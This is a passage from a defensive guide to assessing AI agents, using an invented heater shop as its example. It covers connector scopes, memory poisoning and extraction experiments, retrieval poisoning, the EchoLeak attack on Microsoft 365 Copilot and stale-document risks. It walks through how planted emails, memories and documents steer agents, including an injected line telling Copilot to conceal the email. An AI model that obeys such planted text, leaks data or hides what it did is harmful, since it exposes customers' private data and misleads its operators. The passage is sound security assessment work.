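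The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample probably leaves out better-protected servers, so the result doesn't show that all OAuth connectors are insecure. The sample included only servers that let new programs register themselves automatically, and the team had to exclude 316 because strict company access controls prevented testing.

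*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP plugins and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used functions that access the computer's own resources. The plugins may need these functions, so the figures show how common powerful access is but not how much of it is excessive.

Neither study counts the permissions that an agent holds but never uses, the number an assessor would most want. An organisation can calculate it for its own agents by comparing the scopes it has granted with those that appear in its logs.

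### Does reach matter more than the model?

Kumar argues that organisations preparing for fundamental rights impact assessments mistakenly focus on the AI system and its effects on decisions, while very few examine the permissions that determine what information it can retrieve. Those permissions limit even a sophisticated model. Kumar wants assessors to ask whether an agent can search email, personnel files and legal documents, whether it combines information from them, and whether each user's permissions apply.

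The Drift breach supports this argument. The attacker could use the stolen tokens regardless of how good the chat agent's model was, and each customer's possible loss depended on what the tokens gave access to. Even a perfect assessment of Drift's answers would therefore not have revealed the danger.

Other harms depend much less on what the connector can reach. Assessors can test this by imagining the agent first without the connector, then with the connector and a model that makes no mistakes.

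| Harm | Without the connector | With a faultless model | What mainly decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker learns about Marta's surgery | Stops | Probably remains, since the answer is accurate | Reach |
| A stranger's email makes the agent leak an address | Stops | Stops, if the model never follows the stranger | Reach and model |
| A customer follows wrong advice about a heater | Can remain, because the model may answer from its training | Stops | Model |
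| A manager uses the agent to rank pasted-in job applications by irrelevant criteria | Remains | Remains, if the agent applies the manager's criteria correctly | Use |

A connector's access determines the largest possible loss from a leak, and the model affects how often leaks occur. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool poisoning tests, attacks succeeded about 124 times as often against the worst model as against the best. Restricting an order lookup from 40,000 customers to one cuts the number of people a single call can expose by a factor of 40,000. Severity isn't exactly proportional to the number of records, but the comparison suggests why narrowing access is often a better first step than changing the model. Narrower access also continues to limit losses when the supplier changes the model.

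Kumar is right that assessors should examine an agent's reach separately, but looking only at connectors would miss unfair decisions, bad advice and the effects of the agent working as intended. The safest approach is to examine reach first, because assessors can establish it from the settings, and then assess the model and its use within those limits.

### The connector record

The connector record accompanies the tool record. Here it is for the shop's mailbox agent:

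| Field | Mailbox | Order system |
|---|---|---|
| Systems reached | Customer mailbox and address book | Orders, customer accounts and invoices |
| Scopes granted | Read, send, delete, change settings | Read and edit all records |
| Scopes used in the past 90 days | Read, send | Read orders |
| Whose rights apply | The shop's, for every request | The shop's, for every request |
| Whose personal data is in reach | Everyone who has written since 2019 | 40,000 customers |
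| Token life | One hour, but the software can renew it indefinitely | Fixed key with no expiry |
| Owner | Head of customer service | A developer who left in May |
| Way to revoke | Mail provider's admin page; took four minutes in a test on 3 November | Unknown |

The shop can start by comparing the scopes it granted with the scopes the agent has used. The agent has never changed the mailbox settings, but someone who controlled it could set up a rule that forwards every incoming email to an outsider. Removing the mailbox settings scope would not affect the agent's daily work. A 90-day window may miss a yearly task, but the shop can grant the scope again when it needs it.

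The personal data field shows that the connector can reach seven years of emails, but the agent needs only recent ones. Limiting access by date is another easy improvement. If the mail provider doesn't offer a scope for that, the shop can move old messages to an archive that the connector can't reach.

The order system is the more urgent problem. Its key never expires, the key's owner has left, and nobody knows how to revoke it. If the key leaked, the shop might have to shut down the order system to stop an intruder. The shop should appoint a new owner, replace the key with one that can only read orders, and then test that the new key can be revoked.

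Even a tested way to revoke access may be too slow if a person has to use it. In *Thought for the week*, an October 2026 opinion piece, Hengesbaugh argues that companies should consider revoking access automatically because attacks may now move too fast for a person to interrupt. The Airbyte incident somewhat supports this. Tricot reports that just over four hours passed between the first access to credentials and the company's decision to treat the event as a security incident. The full shutdown came about six hours later.

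A false alarm also cuts the connection. If the mailbox agent normally opens 30 orders an hour, the shop could suspend its key at 200. A false alarm would leave some customers waiting for a reply, which is a minor harm compared with exposing 40,000 records. For an agent that orders urgent medical supplies, an unnecessary shutdown could hurt someone, so the organisation would need people ready to take over before automating the shutdown.

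## Threats from memory that persists between sessions

Removing a connector does not delete what the agent has already copied into memory, so an assessor needs to know what the agent stores as well as which systems it can reach.

### The life of a memory record

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory record into six phases. Most of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes memory software. For example, a customer of the heater shop might write in March that she is staying with her sister while her heating is off, and ask the shop to send a spare part there.

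1. **Write.** The agent saves a note when it closes the case. A user can ask an agent to remember something, but many systems also write notes unprompted after a conversation, a web search or a message from another agent.
2. **Store.** Software shortens the note, merges it with older ones and indexes it, often with the help of a language model. "Staying with her sister" may become "lives at her sister's address".
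3. **Retrieve.** In June the customer orders a thermostat. The software searches for notes that resemble her email and puts the closest few in the prompt.
4. **Execute.** The model treats the note as background and requests delivery to the sister's address.
5. **Share.** The shop's invoicing agent copies the address into its own memory.
6. **Forget.** The customer complains and a clerk deletes the note, but the invoicing agent still has its copy.

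This error can occur without an attacker, and it began during storage, a step that nobody at the shop normally sees. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Summarising can also make an attacker's claim sound more confident. Once the software has turned the claim into a general lesson, it may rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative.

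### Why the cause and the harm are hard to connect

In an ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text and the harmful action occur in the same run, so one log contains both. Memory can separate them. The false returns address in the shop's threat model could reach a customer like this:

| Date | Event | Why it looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A fraudster posing as a courier writes that returns now go to a new depot | The email contains no command |
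| 31 March | The agent summarises the month's delivery news in one note | The summary matches what the agent read |
| 20 April | Another customer asks where to return a heater, and the agent gives the depot's address | The reply answers the question |

A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot connect the first row to the last. The customer who loses the heater has never dealt with the fraudster, and blocking the fraudster's email address in April would not remove the note.

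Logs therefore need to last at least as long as the notes. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days but keeps notes indefinitely, nobody can find out in April where the address came from.

### Experiments on memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile records into an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past questions with the agent's own reasoning and reuse them as examples. The attacker adds a false claim to some questions, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's name, and the agent saves reasoning based on it. The attacker gradually shortens the claim until the saved questions look normal. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent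 retrieves these records and looks up the wrong patient.

The researchers tested a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the attacker's reasoning. The latter rate ranged from 57% for attacks that swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Harmless records sometimes weakened the attack. In a smaller test, the success rate for patient swaps fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but the rate for the shopping agent hardly changed.

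*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a document to plant poisoned records in an agent's memory. A data-analysis agent running GPT-4o read the document and ran its code, which created a memory store with 100 harmless records and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as past successes. They made up 9% of the store but 23 of the 48 records (48%) that the agent retrieved for 12 ordinary queries. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have taken the shortcuts.

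In a memory control-flow attack, a stored instruction changes which tools an agent uses or the order in which it uses them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, planted such instructions through ordinary conversation, then cleared the conversation and gave the agents harmless tasks. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks. The agents chose the risky version of a tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests and put steps in an unsafe order in 52.8% to 69.4%. They did neither when they had only harmless memories or no memories at all.

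These rates are high partly because agents are supposed to remember preferences. If a user does prefer one tool, choosing it is a fault only when that conflicts with the operator's rules. The experiment matters most for agents that store preferences from people who have no right to set them. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't work while the bad note remained in memory, and the agent returned to the risky tool in later tasks every time.

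In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) influenced which tool an agent chose without giving it an explicit order. They added three records to a memory store of 300 harmless ones: a false fact, a false incident report and a false policy, all favouring a risky tool. The attack's success rate ranged from 50.5% to 85.9% across ten models and three sets of tasks. Three records of the same type worked less well, so the agents seem to have treated the different types as independent evidence. The success rate fell to 43.1% when the store grew to 2,000 records.

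Newer models remain vulnerable. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested six models from the DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8 and GPT-5.6 families with one memory system. An attack delivered through social interaction manipulated the models' choice of tools in 68% to 84% of tests and leaked private data in 50% to 74%.

An assessor should check which attempts each success rate includes. *InjecMEM* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one interaction. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the planted record, but 35.6% of the time overall.

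It helps to estimate the chances of writing, retrieving and acting on a false memory separately. A rate per conversation can understate the risk, because a saved claim can cause harm in every later conversation where it is relevant. As an invented example, suppose the shop's agent saves a false claim in 60% of tests, retrieves it in half of the relevant conversations and acts on it in 80% of those. The chance of harm in any one relevant conversation is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%. If, once the claim is saved, the outcome of each conversation is independent of the others, the probability of at least one harmful reply in ten relevant conversations is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or almost 60%.

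### Which assumptions hold in deployed products

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Where it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Users share one memory | Dong and colleagues | Agents that serve many people through one account |
| The agent saves outsiders' claims without approval | Dong and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | Agents that write notes automatically, including the shop's |
| The agent runs code it finds in documents | Srivastava and He | Some coding and data-analysis agents, but not the shop's |
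| The attacker can write directly to the store | Zhang and colleagues, in their main tests | After a break-in at the memory supplier, or with an insider's help |
| The attacker knows how the software rewrites notes | Zhang and colleagues | Open-source memory software |

The first assumption is the most disputed. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes production systems as keeping each user's memory separate, which would block MINJA in its basic form. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder. The shop's customers don't log in, so its agent can separate their notes only by email address. The mail system must therefore first verify that a message came from that address.

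Attacks on memory can still work without direct access to the store. When Zhang and colleagues delivered their records through conversation instead, success fell by an average of only 9.9% across four models. Summarising notes before storage gave more protection in Xu and colleagues' tests, cutting the share of instructions that reached memory from nearly 100% to between 61% and 64%, but every instruction that got through still worked.

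Most of these experiments used research agents or open-source memory software, so their rates do not predict how a particular commercial product will behave. A buyer can also ask the vendor about these assumptions.

### Extracting private data from memory

Attackers can also try to read an agent's memory. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), researchers sent 30 requests each to a health-records agent and a shopping agent. Both agents ran GPT-4o and had 200 stored records, which were not separated by user. The requests asked for past examples in a form that fit the agent's normal work. For example, a request could get the shopping agent to type other people's requests into a search box. The researchers recovered 50 private queries from the health-records agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

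Each request could expose only the three or four records that the software retrieved for it, so a lower retrieval limit reduces the loss per request. The shopping agent leaked 26 queries when it matched records by meaning and 46 when it matched them by spelling.

A later attack, ADAM, uses the agent's answers to choose its next questions. According to Lin and colleagues, an ADAM attempt counts as successful if it recovers at least one new record, so a high success rate would not mean that the attacker had obtained most of the memory. Other attacks test only whether a known record is in the memory. That can be enough to cause harm if, for example, a violent former partner wants to know whether someone has ordered a heater for a new home.

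Separate memories do not prevent theft through a tool, because the model can pass details from a user's memories to the tool as arguments. In *Isolated but Exposed*, a malicious tool extracted up to 80% of a user's records, or 47% when the user triggered it only 20 times. The attack also used memory to keep its influence in later sessions. Argument checks like those for refunds can limit such leaks too. For example, a courier's tool needs only an address and a parcel weight, so code should reject anything else.

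### Defences that record where memories came from

Srivastava and He propose that an agent should cryptographically sign records of its successful experiences and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would stop an outsider from adding records directly, but it would not stop the false depot address, because the agent wrote that note itself and would have signed it.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by also recording which earlier texts influenced each note. Their system, MemLineage, works in four steps:

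1. It signs each new record and adds a fingerprint of it to a log that makes later tampering detectable.
2. It lists the record's "parents", meaning the stored texts that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence.
3. It gives the record the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold. The levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external).
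4. Before a sensitive action, it checks whether the action relies on untrusted memory. If so, it can refuse the action, ask a person or substitute a value from a trusted source.

Suppose a note about returns has two parents, the fraudster's email (level 3, weight 0.8) and the shop's policy (level 0, weight 0.6). With a threshold of 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. If the system had given the email a weight of only 0.2, just the policy would count and the note would wrongly get level 0. A high threshold therefore weakens the protection.

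The same failure can develop over several summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous link's weight, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below the threshold. The fifth summary therefore loses its warning label even though its content still comes from the email.

The method adds little delay. Writing a record took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved records took about 0.7, whereas a model call typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These figures exclude the optional language model that estimates the weights, which adds a call for every write. Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids this call but labels more notes as untrusted.

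In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests can confirm that the rules work as designed, but not that the system will assign the right weights in practice. The tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and never did with MemLineage, but the 95% confidence interval for the protected agent's rate extends to 16%.

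MemLineage fails if a parent is missing from the list, because it then treats the new note as trusted. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows, a reminder that the user had saved directly. The system does not check whether a trusted statement is true, so it would accept a clerk's typing error. It is also not designed to prevent the leaks described above.

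A simpler defence is to store the operator's rules separately from users' preferences and tell the model that the rules take priority. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini from nearly 100% to between 5.6% and 8.3%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded 63.9% of the time in one framework and 100% in the other. The shop could enforce the separation more firmly if its code inserted the returns address from the shop's settings, so that no memory could change it.

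### Outdated notes, mixed-up customers and incomplete deletion

A true note can become false without anyone editing it, for example when a customer moves house, recovers from an illness or asks the shop not to phone any more. A note about something that can change needs an expiry date or a fresh check before the agent acts on it. Deleting rarely used notes is a poor substitute, because a wrong address that the agent retrieves every month would stay in memory.

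An agent can also reinforce false notes by mentioning them to users. In simulations that Lin and colleagues describe, agents repeated or assumed personal details, and users' replies then strengthened the stored profile. If the shop's agent keeps mentioning a customer's "elderly mother", the customer may reveal more about the mother's health than the shop needs to know.

When customers share one memory store, the agent may retrieve one customer's details for another because their questions are similar. For example, if two customers report the same fault and the first mentioned that she was pregnant and worried about fumes, the agent might tell the second that the fault is "especially urgent given your pregnancy". In tests with invented users, keeping separate stores, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each retrieved note could each block such leaks. As with order lookups,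 code should limit the agent to the current customer's records.

Deletion is difficult because one statement can end up in many places. Lin and colleagues list conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons, shared stores and audit records. Deleting the visible note may leave the copies in all of these places, and restoring an old backup can bring the note back. Deleting everything derived from a source can also destroy a lot of useful memory.

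One experiment measured how much an agent loses when source messages are deleted. It used a system called LinEra, which makes memories unreadable if they are recorded as derived from a deleted source. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four messages. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with long summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with short ones. An organisation that expects deletion requests should therefore keep summaries short and never combine several customers' data in one summary.

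### The memory record

The memory record joins the tool and connector records. The shop's agent keeps notes about customers and general lessons about answering mail:

| Field | Customer notes | General lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The agent, so in effect anyone who emails the shop | The agent, using its customer notes |
| Whose data | Customers and people they mention | Supposedly nobody's, but 4 of 50 sampled lessons named a customer |
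| Shared or separate | One store, with no filter by customer | Shared across all conversations |
| Retention | No expiry | No expiry |
| Provenance | Date only | None |
| Copies for recovery | Nightly backups, kept for 30 days | Nightly backups, kept for 30 days |
| Deletion test | Failed on 12 November: a backup restored the deleted note | Failed on 12 November: a lesson still mentioned the test customer's illness |

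The lessons are the more urgent problem because any customer's email can influence them, they affect every reply, and nobody can trace their origin. The shop should switch lessons off, delete the existing ones and let staff write any general guidance. It should then filter customer notes by owner and give each note an expiry date and a link to its source email. The shop should also keep backups for longer than 30 days, because it might discover a poisoned note only after the last clean copy is gone.

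For the deletion test, the shop can invent a customer with a distinctive detail, such as an unusual illness, and let the agent handle several emails from them. The tester first confirms that the agent recalls the detail, since otherwise its absence later would not show that deletion worked. After deleting the customer's data, the tester asks about the detail in several ways and searches the summaries, logs and other agents' memories. The tester then restores a backup in a test environment and repeats the checks. Another invented customer's notes should remain at the end, because a system that erases everyone's memory would also pass the earlier checks.

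The shop may need very little memory, because the agent can look up each customer's current address and purchases in the order system each time. If the only useful notes concern preferred language and length of reply, two fixed fields with a short list of permitted values could replace the free text. A fraudster could still change a preference, but the fields could not hold a false returns address or details of another customer's illness.

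## Threats from the documents an agent retrieves

Even without free-text memory, the shop's agent would read text that other people wrote, because it searches the heater manuals, the returns policy and older emails for help with each answer. An assessor needs to know who can add text to these sources, who is allowed to see it and whether it is still true.

### How retrieval works

Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return a heater after three weeks?"

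1. Before any question arrives, software splits each document into short passages. A passage may be only a few hundred characters long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores these lists in an index.
3. The software turns the question into a list of numbers too, and looks for the passages whose lists are most similar. Some systems match keywords instead, and hybrid search combines the two.
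4. In many systems, a second model called a reranker then reads the question alongside each of the best candidates and puts them in a new order.
5. The software adds the top few passages, often five, to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

The index is a copy, so if the shop corrects its returns policy, the agent will keep using the old version until the software indexes the document again.

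### A planted passage has to succeed twice

Document poisoning means planting false or hostile text in a collection so that an agent will use it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) says an attack succeeds only if the search returns the planted passage for the attacker's chosen question and the passage then leads the model to the attacker's answer. The paper's tests on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages show why an attacker needs both. For each question, the researchers planted five passages, and the search returned five passages in total.

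| What the planted passages contained | Share of them that the search returned | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Only text that matched the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The full attack also succeeded 99% of the time in a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91% of the time in one of 8.8 million. The set-up favoured the attacker, since five planted passages could take all five places in the prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method succeeded 58% of the time with one planted passage, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reached with five on the same collection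 and model.

### Does the search find planted text in realistic systems?

Many studies of prompt injection place the hostile text directly in front of the model, without testing whether it would be retrieved. Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They planted one item for each of 100 questions per collection and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

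The search never returned an item containing an ordinary malicious instruction. The researchers then had a program add a few words that made the item resemble the expected question. With five to ten word fragments added, the search returned the item almost every time in seven collections. The two hardest collections needed about 15 fragments, and there the search typically returned the item more than 80% of the time. Preparing an item for one question cost as little as $0.21.

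The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the quality of the genuine documents' answers to the question did, because the planted item had to outrank the fifth-best of them. The shop is therefore most exposed on subjects its own documents barely cover. If it has written nothing about a new recall, a planted page on the recall has almost no competition, so filling such gaps improves security as well as customer service.

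The attacker also has to guess the question and the embedding model. Guessing the question may be easy, since many customers will ask how to return a heater, and even a partial guess can work. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), knowing two random words from a long scientific query was enough to expose 39.5% of queries to planted text under hybrid search. Guessing the embedding model is harder. Items that Chang and colleagues prepared with one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the target used an OpenAI model.

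Their main tests used embedding search alone, without a reranker. Two other studies suggest that a fuller system stops many older attacks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), adding document splitting and reranking cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 88% to 13%. Splitting can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that carries the false answer. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop, from 73% to between 32% and 35%, with rerankers trained only on harmless documents. The success rate of plain prompt injections fell from 67% to under 5%.

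Both teams then designed attacks for the fuller system. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, and the best of four published defences only reduced that to 69%. Yang and colleagues changed about 1% of the text in their planted documents and could still mislead the system with a single document. A reranker is worth having, partly because it also made answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but the assessor should count it as protection only against careless attackers.

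The second condition depends more on the agent. Chang and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4o a real employee's mailbox from the Enron email archive, planted one email for each of ten common questions, and asked those questions. The agent sent a phishing link to everyone in the contact list in 92% to 99% of runs, but ran a program that stole login keys in only 2% to 4%. When a team of agents did the same work, the theft succeeded in up to 80% of runs, perhaps because the agent that ran the program never saw the email and acted on a request from another agent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may be better at ignoring the email, but the search would still return it.

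### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of this kind in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information but do not repeat it.

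| Event | Boundary crossed | Why it was not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email that reads like a business request to its human recipient | From the outside world into the company's mailbox | The filter for prompt injection did not recognise it |
| The employee later asks Copilot about internal work, and the search returns the email together with confidential material | From untrusted text into the same prompt as company secrets | Nothing kept the two apart |
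| Copilot follows the email and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer | From the model to the employee's screen | The filter for outside links missed one way of writing them |
| The chat window tries to load an image from that address | From the company to the attacker's server | The list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on |

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attacker could have obtained any confidential information that Copilot had in its prompt at that moment.

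Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed them on its own servers in May without customers needing to do anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the whole chain could work in a widely used product, but not of how often such thefts occur.

Data could leave Copilot through the program that displayed its answers. An assessor who looked only at its list of tools might have missed this, because Copilot could not send emails on its own. The workflow map therefore needs an arrow from the model's answer to the program that displays it, with a note of whether that program loads images or previews links automatically.

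The filters also all failed because each had to detect something harmful in a form its designers had not expected. Reddy and Gujral recommend a limit that doesn't depend on detection. Copilot would answer questions about internal work from internal sources, and would search outsiders' emails only when the user asked for them. Its answers could then omit useful information, since an employee who asks about a late delivery may need the supplier's email. Their comparison of defences is theoretical, but the reasoning is sound for this attack, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its prompt.

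Customers could not have repaired Copilot's filters in 2025, but they could have restricted which files it could search. File access is still the part of such a service that the buyer controls.

### When the search shows people the wrong documents

A company can leak its own documents without an attacker. Dehghantanha warns that a search without built-in access control may return documents the user has no right to see. Many products do check permissions, but they often rely on a copy of those permissions.

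Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* explains that access depends on permission data that the index collects along with the documents. Changes to permissions at the source therefore do not affect searches until the software indexes the affected documents again. Microsoft's sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", also update only after the next successful indexing run. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a similar arrangement for group membership, which Amazon's cloud service works out from data it gathered earlier.

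Suppose Tom moves from the personnel department to the warehouse on Monday morning, and the shop's index updates on Sunday nights. The office agent could show Tom personnel files for almost a week after he lost the right to open them. On average, a weekly update leaves old permissions in force for three and a half days, and a daily one for 12 hours. If updates fail and nobody notices, old permissions could stay in force indefinitely. The shop should have an alarm for failed updates and a way to remove a document from the index immediately.

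Copying permissions correctly is also hard. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, a document can inherit its permissions from the site or folder above it, so the indexing program has to work out who can open each document. Microsoft (2026) calls this the key challenge. Some designs leave part of the check to the customer's application. With the "security filters" that Microsoft describes, the application passes the user's identity to the search as text. If a programming error makes the application pass the wrong identity, the search returns documents meant for someone else.

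Copying permissions exactly doesn't protect files whose original permissions are too broad, such as a personnel folder shared with all staff by mistake. Before launch, the shop can look for such files by logging in as an ordinary employee and searching for words such as "salary", "diagnosis" and "dismissal". It can also index only the sites it has chosen. Microsoft recommends giving the indexing program no access at first, then having an administrator approve each site.

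Old support cases in the index can mix customers' data, as a shared memory store can. The search has to exclude other customers' cases before it chooses the top five results, or the shop has to remove personal details before indexing. Schneider notes that a cache, which stores recent search results to save time, can serve a poisoned passage to later users. A cache that doesn't separate results by customer could also serve one customer's case to another.

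### When the documents are wrong or out of date

An outdated document can mislead an agent as effectively as a planted one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had changed. They asked models about these cases without any documents, then counted how often one outdated document turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With GPT-5.5, this happened to 74 of 83 medical answers (89%).

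Telling the models to follow the document made them switch to the outdated answer more often. The rate rose from 30% to 66% of medical cases for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model. Many companies give their agents similar instructions, such as "answer only from our manuals", to prevent made-up answers. Such instructions do help when the manuals are right, since the models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

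The shop may be worse off than these figures suggest. The study counted only questions that the model could answer correctly without help. No model has learned the shop's current returns policy in training, so the agent has no prior knowledge to check an old copy against.

Adding a date to each document isn't enough to stop models from repeating outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same 50 old documents with different "today" dates, and the answers changed only slightly. When the text also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. A search that favoured newer documents reduced errors by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could make it favour outdated ones.

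A line such as "valid until 31 March 2026, replaced by version 4" is more useful than "published in 2023". This line has to accompany every passage, because splitting a document can separate a warning on page one from the rule on page seven. Where possible, the shop should take replaced documents out of the index and keep them in an archive that the agent can't search.

Sources can also conflict when both are current. The shop's policy might allow returns for 30 days while a manufacturer's leaflet allows 14. If the search finds only the leaflet, the agent will give the shorter period without expressing doubt. The shop needs a written order of priority. It could say, for example, that the shop's policy overrides leaflets on returns and the manufacturer's manual overrides everything on safety. For a few critical facts, code can insert the approved text, as with the returns address.

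The software can rank retrieved passages only if it knows where each one came from. A paragraph pasted into a shared file with no author, date or link to the original can't be ranked or checked, but it may still look convincing in an answer. A citation helps a reviewer by showing that the agent found a statement in a document, but the document may be old, mistaken or planted. Several citations add little if the documents all contain the same copied error. Reviewers should check a sample of answers against both the cited passage and the authoritative source behind it, such as the manufacturer's current safety notice.

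### The source record

Each retrieval source gets a record, next to those for tools, connectors and memory. The shop's agent has two sources, and a manager has proposed adding web search:

| Field | Internal library | Shared mailbox | Open web (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add or edit | Four staff members, plus a program that turns solved cases into help articles | Anyone with an email account | Anyone with a website |
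| How soon changes appear | After the nightly run; a test deletion took 19 hours | Within minutes | Unknown |
| How permissions are checked | No check; the shop considers everything public | No check; the agent can search every customer's mail | No check; the pages are public |
| Owner | Nobody since May | Head of customer service | Nobody at the shop |
| Expiry | 6 of 80 documents state one | None | Rarely stated |
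| Share of untrusted content in search results | 12% | 71% | 100% |

The internal library is less safe than it looks. As its first row shows, the program that writes help articles copies customers' words into a source that everyone regards as the shop's own. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes this route, in which an attacker submits a support ticket or product review that later becomes part of the knowledge base. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The articles may also contain personal details, so the shop is probably wrong to believe that the library holds nothing private. A member of staff should approve each article before the software indexes it.

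The last row counts passages in search results because counting the whole collection would understate the risk. One planted passage among a million is 0.0001% of the collection, but it is 20% of the passages the model reads if it is among the five that the search returns. The shop can measure the share by running 50 typical questions and checking who wrote each returned passage. This check covers normal use, so it won't reveal a passage that an attacker has prepared for a question outside the sample.

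Kim and colleagues rank agents by whether they use no external data, predefined external data or arbitrary external data. An assessor should classify a mailbox as arbitrary data, like the open web, because strangers write much of its content, even though the shop chose the mailbox in advance.

The mailbox is arguably the more dangerous of the two because it holds both strangers' text and customers' private details, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. The shop could let the agent search only the current customer's messages, which would keep a stranger's email out of everyone else's answers. The customer's own messages could still contain an attack, but the search would not expose other people's details to it.

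Open web search exposes no private data by itself, but it gives the shop the least control over accuracy. The shop can't correct a false page, give it an expiry date or make a search company drop it. Relying on public reference sites would only partly solve this. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the agent needs the web mainly for recall notices, the shop could limit it to the manufacturers' sites and the official product safety register, and have a person approve any other site before the agent uses it.

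## Assessing the effects on people outside the organisation

The records for tools, connectors, memory and documents show what an agent can reach and do. In an impact assessment, the organisation works out the consequences for each affected party (any person or group the system can affect, whether or not they use it).

The procedure below follows the clauses of ISO/IEC 42005 on carrying out an assessment (5.7 to 5.12) and on documenting people, impacts and measures (6.7 to 6.9).

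1. Set the impact scales and the thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses (5.7). The organisation should do this before it looks at a particular agent, so that nobody bends the scale to get the result they want.
2. List the people directly affected, then other interested parties (6.7).
3. Describe the benefits and harms to each group, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse (6.8).
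4. Judge how severe each harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it (5.8 and 5.9).
5. Consult some of the people affected, and correct the earlier steps.
6. Choose measures to reduce the harms and extend the benefits (6.9).
7. Record the results, get approval, and keep checking them after launch (5.10 to 5.12).

Consultation has no clause of its own, so it is easy to skip. It usually adds people and harms to the list, so the assessor should expect to go through steps 2 to 4 at least twice.

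### Finding affected parties on the workflow map

An assessor can identify the groups an agent affects by asking, at each arrow on the workflow map, who wrote the data, whom it is about, and who will receive it or act on it. For the heater shop's agent, the assessor would find many groups besides customers, who might be the only group mentioned on the approval form ("answers customers' questions about their orders").

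| Place on the map | People the description leaves out | What could happen to them |
|---|---|---|
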